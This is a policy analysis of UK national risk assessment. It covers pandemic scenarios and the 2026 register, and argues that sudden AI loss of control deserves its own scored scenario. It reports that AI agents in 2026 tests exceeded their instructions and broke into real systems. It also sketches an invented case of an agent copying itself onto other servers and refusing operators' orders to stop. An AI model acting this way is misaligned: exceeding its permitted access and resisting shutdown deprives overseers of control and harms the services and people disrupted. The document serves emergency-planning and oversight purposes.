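| Effects on vulnerable people | Guidance issued in October 2024, and work with an expert group | Updated guidance (November 2025) |
| Capacity and capabilities | Pilot by 2026 of a method that considers preparedness instead of likelihood | Work begun with the Royal Academy of Engineering (July 2025) |

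On the first part, the government agreed that planners should not rely on a single scenario, and said Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to generate several. But it in effect kept the method, calling a plausible yet challenging worst case the "appropriate benchmark" for building general capabilities.

Hallett had also recommended abolishing the lead government department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society. The government refused, arguing that the department with daily responsibility for a sector knows it best, but it gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in risks with a catastrophic impact score of 5. By July 2025 the Cabinet Office was co-leading the work on each of these risks and had written an internal operational plan for each. These risks now get attention from the centre of government however unlikely they are, which partly follows the engineers'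 advice to give likelihood less weight.

### What the review and the pilot have produced

In July 2025 the UK government (2025) promised to start reviewing the NSRA's method later that year. The review would examine how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. A year later the Cabinet Office said the review was still under way and that it would implement the lessons from 2027. Any change to the use of single scenarios will therefore come at least two and a half years after Hallett asked for it.

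The pilot is meant to assess the country's capabilities against a broader range of scenarios, as well as the impact of those scenarios. In July 2025 the government was recruiting academics and industry experts to advise on the method. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 account of progress on risk assessment doesn't mention the pilot. No findings from the review or the pilot appear to have been published by early December 2026, five years after the engineers proposed the pilot.

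The government has made more progress on outside challenge, which witnesses to the Lords committee had found lacking in 2021. By July 2025 it had set up five independently chaired groups of technical and scientific experts to review risks during each round of updates, and it planned three more. In 2026 it also appointed a "red team" to look for weaknesses in its internal assessment of 23 response capabilities. That assessment doesn't replace the pilot, because it measures preparedness against planning assumptions that set out reasonable worst cases.

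The digital tool, the Risk and Insight Navigator, lets officials see how risks connect and which effects would be worse if several risks occurred at once. It responds directly to the complaint that the NSRA treated each emergency in isolation, but it only helps if departments use it when they plan. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) concluded in *Are we ready?* that most plans still dealt with one emergency at a time rather than several that happened together or set each other off.

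### The 2026 register

The July 2026 register has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 "linked scenarios". The new entries include disruption of the criminal justice system, interference in democracy and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The government also added more information on the consequences that many emergencies share and the capabilities needed to deal with them.

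The "linked scenarios" are probably alternative versions of the same risk, rather than chains of different emergencies. Five risks on the 2026 matrix, including flooding, have 13 lettered versions between them, eight more than if each had only one. If that reading is right, the register still doesn't score any combination of different emergencies.

Pandemics still have a single entry, rated catastrophic. The government now presents it as "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for an unknown pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It has kept the old assumption that half the population falls ill, but now adds that the true share could be higher or lower. This describes the risk more honestly than the 2019 influenza scenario did.

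A wider set of health scenarios exists outside the register. In January 2025 the government cited work in which the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) was using an adapted version of the NSRA method to study more hazards, including scenarios in which countermeasures work. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* gives a reasonable worst case for each hazard and an estimate of its likelihood over five years. UKHSA launched it in June 2026 with separate pandemic scenarios for influenza and a new coronavirus.

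The agency's likelihood estimates are hard to reconcile with the register's. GB News reported in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* that the chance of these pandemics was over 25%, the band above the register's 5–25%. In the influenza scenario it described, more than half the population falls ill and 4% need hospital care, which is about as severe as the register's scenario. A 25% chance over five years is about 5.6% a year, or one such pandemic every 18 years. The agency's estimate, like the register's score, may combine the chance of any pandemic with the harm of a severe one.

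### One benchmark or several

The government argues that a single benchmark keeps planning proportionate. Planners have to decide how many hospital beds or mortuary places to plan for, and a range of scenarios doesn't give them one number. A capability built for the benchmark should also be useful in other versions of the event. This reasoning works well for quantities, because a country that can manage the excess deaths in the worst case can manage them in a milder one.

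A single scenario works less well when versions of a risk need different kinds of preparation. Ventilators and face masks would do little against a sexually transmitted pandemic, even one that killed as many people as influenza. The register's rule is that a version needing significantly different planning should have its own scenario. Officials applied that rule to four livestock diseases, and there seems to be no good reason not to apply it to human pandemics.

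Departments may consider these differences later, when they write their plans, and there is some evidence that they do. The March 2026 *Pandemic preparedness strategy* from the health department (DHSC) covers several routes of transmission and accepts that no two pandemics are identical, even if the same pathogen causes them. The department also intended to write a plan for respiratory diseases first and then adapt it to the other routes. But if nobody scores the variations or tests capabilities against them, a department can list them and still prepare only for the benchmark. The missing SARS plan is a reason not to assume that departments will make such preparations.

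Hallett therefore has the better argument on pandemics, though writing several scenarios for all 95 entries would be wasteful. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the benchmark for every risk and add scenarios only for the gravest. The published 2026 matrix has just six entries in its catastrophic row. For pandemics, the most useful addition would be a scenario in which a coronavirus escapes containment but testing, tracing and distancing can slow it. Planners could use it to estimate how many tests and tracers they need, which they can't do with an unmitigated scenario. The Cabinet Office could build on the separate coronavirus scenario that UKHSA has already written.

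## Where AI fits in UK national risk assessment

The 2026 register has one scenario for pandemics and almost certainly none for AI loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, and the register treats it mainly as something that worsens cyber attacks and other emergencies. Since summer 2026, ministers have also begun to prepare for sudden incidents caused by AI systems themselves, but they have announced no change to the classification.

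### From a foreword to a chronic risk

The government acknowledged an extreme risk from AI before AI appeared in the register. In its first National AI Strategy, in 2021, it said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning a highly capable AI whose goals conflict with people's. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, welcomed this as significant progress.

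AI first featured in the National Risk Register in August 2023, Tech Monitor reported. In the foreword, the UK government wrote that AI brought opportunities "but also a number of risks". Elsewhere it described these risks as "spanning chronic and acute". The examples Tech Monitor gave were more harmful misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness, which are both gradual. The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of that edition to make it easier for emergency planners to use, so AI had no scenario or score.

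The same month, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which had published *Future Proof*, and CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, issued a guide for policymakers, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023). They judged that the UK was not resilient enough to AI risks, according to a law firm's summary, CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023). They suggested looking for risks at three stages: while developers design, train and test a system, when people first use it, and over its longer-term deployment.

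The government then built its expertise on AI largely outside the emergency planning system. In autumn 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up a Central AI Risk Function to assess AI risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, grew out of commitments that governments and companies made at the Bletchley Park summit that November, according to the AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The Government Office for Science wrote a paper in 2023 on the future risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Officials cited it in the Chronic Risks Analysis two years later, but only as evidence of what AI could already do, such as pass exams.

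### The entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The analysis of July 2025 has a four-page entry on AI. The UK Government concentrated on frontier AI and listed these harms:

- misuse of AI for disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material
- unfair decisions that result from biased training data, and attackers' deliberate corruption of that data
- breaches of privacy and copyright
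- disruption to jobs, which could also reduce income tax receipts
- greater global inequality and energy use

Looking further ahead, officials thought open models could help less skilled attackers, and that an AI arms race between countries might make it harder to agree on controls. They gave seven examples of other risks linked to AI. Five were chronic risks, such as organised crime and the dominance of large technology companies. The two acute risks were cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Officials included the second because frontier AI might help somebody design a biological weapon.

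In all these examples, the harm comes from people misusing AI or from its wider effects on society. The entry doesn't mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures.

Evidence on loss of control is limited. Experts have identified theoretical ways it could happen, but its likelihood and impact are uncertain, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. That is a poor reason to leave it out of this particular document, because officials designed the chronic method for risks that are hard to score.

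### What the chronic label changes

| | Acute risk | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Reasonable worst-case scenario | Evidence review, futures workshops and a map of links between risks |
| Likelihood | Percentage band over two or five years | No score |
| Impact | Score from 1 to 5 | Description in words |
| Updates | Ongoing assessment, with the public register updated "at appropriate intervals" | New edition due before the end of this Parliament |
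| Response | Basis for emergency plans and capabilities | Examples of mitigations, which may not be current policy |

Because the government classes AI as a chronic risk, no lead department has to write a worst-case scenario for it, score that scenario and plan a response. Officials do write scenarios for chronic risks, which policymakers can use to test their plans, but they don't score them or treat them as a benchmark.

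The chronic method suits AI better in one respect. The reasonable worst-case method excludes highly unlikely extremes at the start, whereas the UK Government advises organisations that run their own workshops to begin with an exercise that rules nothing out as too improbable. However, the published AI entry contains no such extremes.

AI can still influence the scores of acute risks, because departments have to take chronic risks such as AI into account when they update those scores. For example, the UK government says in its guide to the 2026 register that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and allows less skilled people to carry them out.

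*Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (Cabinet Office, 2026) counts seven new risks in the 2026 edition, but this press release and the guide together name eight. Several concern computer systems, including cyber attacks on water, data and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the global IT outage of July 2024, but none is AI loss of control. Since the 2025 edition treated AI only as a chronic risk, the full 2026 register is very unlikely to have an entry for loss of control. The classified NSRA could still contain one, because the government withholds some sensitive risks from the public version.

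### The other register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without promising this or ruling it out (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said the government kept all its scenarios under review and already covered AI as a chronic risk. He added that DSIT had a separate AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

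Most of what the public knows about that register comes from ministers' written answers in 2024. Bhatti (2024) said the Central AI Risk Function owned it, monitored the risks on it and identified which part of government should own each one. Clark (2024) said the register dated from 2023 and covered risks to national security, the economy and society. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes written answers, an MP asked how many risks the register contained, and the department gave no number but said publication would "commence from Spring 2024". In December 2024 a peer asked whether the government intended to introduce the register, and Vallance (2024) replied by describing the Central AI Risk Function.

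No part of the AI risk register appears to be public as of early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether its loss-of-control scenarios are reasonable worst cases, whether anyone has scored them, or whether any department has to plan for them. The NSRA is classified too, but the government publishes a version of it and shares the original with local resilience forums. Ministers mentioned only departments and regulators in their answers on the AI risk register. Hospitals and councils that haven't seen its scenarios can't use them to prepare for an AI emergency.

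It is also unclear who will look after the register in future. The Government Digital Service's September 2026 guidance, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, encourages departments to send their AI risk logs to the Central AI Risk Function and still places that team in DSIT. By then the AI minister worked in the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department, as the address on a select committee letter shows (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

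AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, but it doesn't fill this gap. It tests what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Emergency planners also need to know how an incident might spread through British companies and public services, and who would deal with it. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government's risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, the minister described AISI's work but didn't say whether it was (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

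### What changed after the summer of 2026

The 2026 register came out on 14 July. Over the summer, AI developers and AISI reported that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond their instructions during tests and got into real computer systems.

In his statement of 7 September, Narayan said that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But he also said that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards. If meeting those standards doesn't protect organisations, their safety depends heavily on how carefully developers contain their own systems. Narayan also warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI capabilities advanced faster than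 the means of controlling them.

The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. On 12 October, the minister told Parliament that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department were planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Ministers are also considering how the regime under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses. A new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, reports to the prime minister. As chief scientific adviser, Vallance told peers in 2021 that a two-year outlook led to the wrong answer.

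Members of Parliament are pressing for further action on AI. In September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. In October, the business committee began a long-term inquiry that will compare the proposals for the bill with the evidence it hears (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The AI Security Institute (2026) sent the prime minister a letter on 29 November, and his office published it the next day. He warned that same day that AI could develop faster than humans can control it (PoliticsHome, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It*, 2026).

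Ministers now openly treat loss of control as a danger that needs an emergency response, a considerable change from the analysis of July 2025. But Narayan's two statements to Parliament don't mention the NSRA or the public register. The government is therefore preparing for an AI emergency without having said where such an emergency fits in the system meant to identify them.

### Chronic, acute or both

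The main argument for the chronic label is that AI does much of its harm through risks that officials already manage. A cyber attack on a hospital needs much the same response whether or not the attacker used AI, and the officials responsible for that risk understand hospitals and attackers. A separate AI entry could count the same harm twice. AI is also changing society over many years, for instance through jobs and disinformation, and no single event represents that well.

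This works for misuse, though it can hide AI's total effect. Most likelihood bands in the register span about a factor of five, so AI could double the chance of many risks without changing any of their scores.

This approach works much less well for loss of control. The owner of a cyber risk estimates what human attackers want and can do, and has no obvious reason to consider an AI system that nobody has told to attack. Loss of control could also happen suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Sudden loss of control fits the government's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event that needs an emergency response, while gradual loss of control fits its definition of a chronic risk.

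In September 2025, before the break-ins, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a broader case for emergency planning. According to a lawyer's summary (Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*), the Centre argued that major AI incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, were becoming more likely as AI grew more powerful and more widely used.

Since 2023 the rule has been that a version of a risk should have its own scenario if it needs significantly different planning, and the government has in effect said that AI incidents do. A major incident involving AI agents could be "quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to handle and would require new expertise and capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). One could argue that the existing scenarios are enough, because an AI incident would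 still disable payments, power or hospital computers, which the register already covers. The old test of representativeness would support that argument, but it would also have counted against a separate scenario for a coronavirus pandemic before 2020.

The government could include AI in both the Chronic Risks Analysis and the register, as it does with similar pairs of risks. Changes in terrorism, changes in cyber threats and animal diseases are in the analysis, while terrorist attacks, cyber attacks and outbreaks of particular animal diseases are in the register. AI's slow effects would stay in the analysis, and a sudden loss of control over AI would get a scenario, a score and an owner in the register.

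### Putting an AI scenario through the method

Writing that scenario would be harder than deciding to have one. In an invented example, not taken from any official document, a large company uses an AI agent to manage its computer systems. The agent copies itself onto other organisations' servers, keeps working after its operators tell it to stop, and disrupts payments and hospital IT across the country for two weeks.

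Officials would first need a lead department, and at least three bodies are already working on the response to such incidents. They would then decide whether to treat the event as an accident or an attack. Accidents are assessed over five years, while attacks are assessed over two and from different kinds of evidence. Nobody intends the harm in this example, so it looks like an accident, but the agent gets past defences much as an attacker would.

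The choice of period matters more than usual because the technology is changing fast. According to tests that AISI published in May 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that rate continued, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. An estimate for the next five years would depend mostly on systems that don't exist yet. Two years seems the better period for a score, provided officials revise it often, but some defences take longer to build.

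No emergency like this has happened, so there is no base rate for its likelihood. The summer's break-ins are precedents for some of the steps, but counting them wouldn't give the annual chance of a two-week national disruption. They happened in tests, and the chance outside tests depends on how many organisations use the controls that would have stopped them. Officials would have to rely on the judgement of experts, who may well disagree by more than one of the register's bands. Officials could publish the range instead of a single score. The disagreement needn't keep the scenario out, since the threshold for inclusion in the secretariat's old guide was only 1 in 100,000 a year.

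The exclusion of "highly unlikely extremes" causes the most trouble for AI, because experts disagree about which extremes are highly unlikely. Officials can use records to judge this for floods. An official who thinks a permanent loss of control is very improbable would stop at the two-week disruption, while one who thinks it is a real possibility would write a far worse scenario. Whoever drafts the scenario would decide the question without having to defend the answer, and readers of the matrix would see only the resulting score.

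It would be safer to write two scenarios, one in which people regain control and one in which they don't, and to state how much experts disagree about the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is a possible starting point. It sorts incidents into three degrees and sets the boundary of the mildest, "deviation", using an economic harm threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. Because this boundary is based on harm, people can use it without first agreeing on how likely an incident is.

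Basing an AI scenario only on the summer's break-ins would repeat the health department's mistake with SARS by assuming that the next incident will be containable.

The impact of the two-week disruption would be easier to score, because the existing scales cover essential services and the economy. The scales would be little use for a lasting loss of control, because none of the seven dimensions measures whether people can ever recover, and the top score for deaths begins just above 1,000.

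Officials could plan a response without a reliable estimate of likelihood. Even a rough scenario would let them rehearse how to distinguish a runaway AI agent from a human attacker, and find out whether anyone in Britain has the authority to shut down the servers the agent is using.
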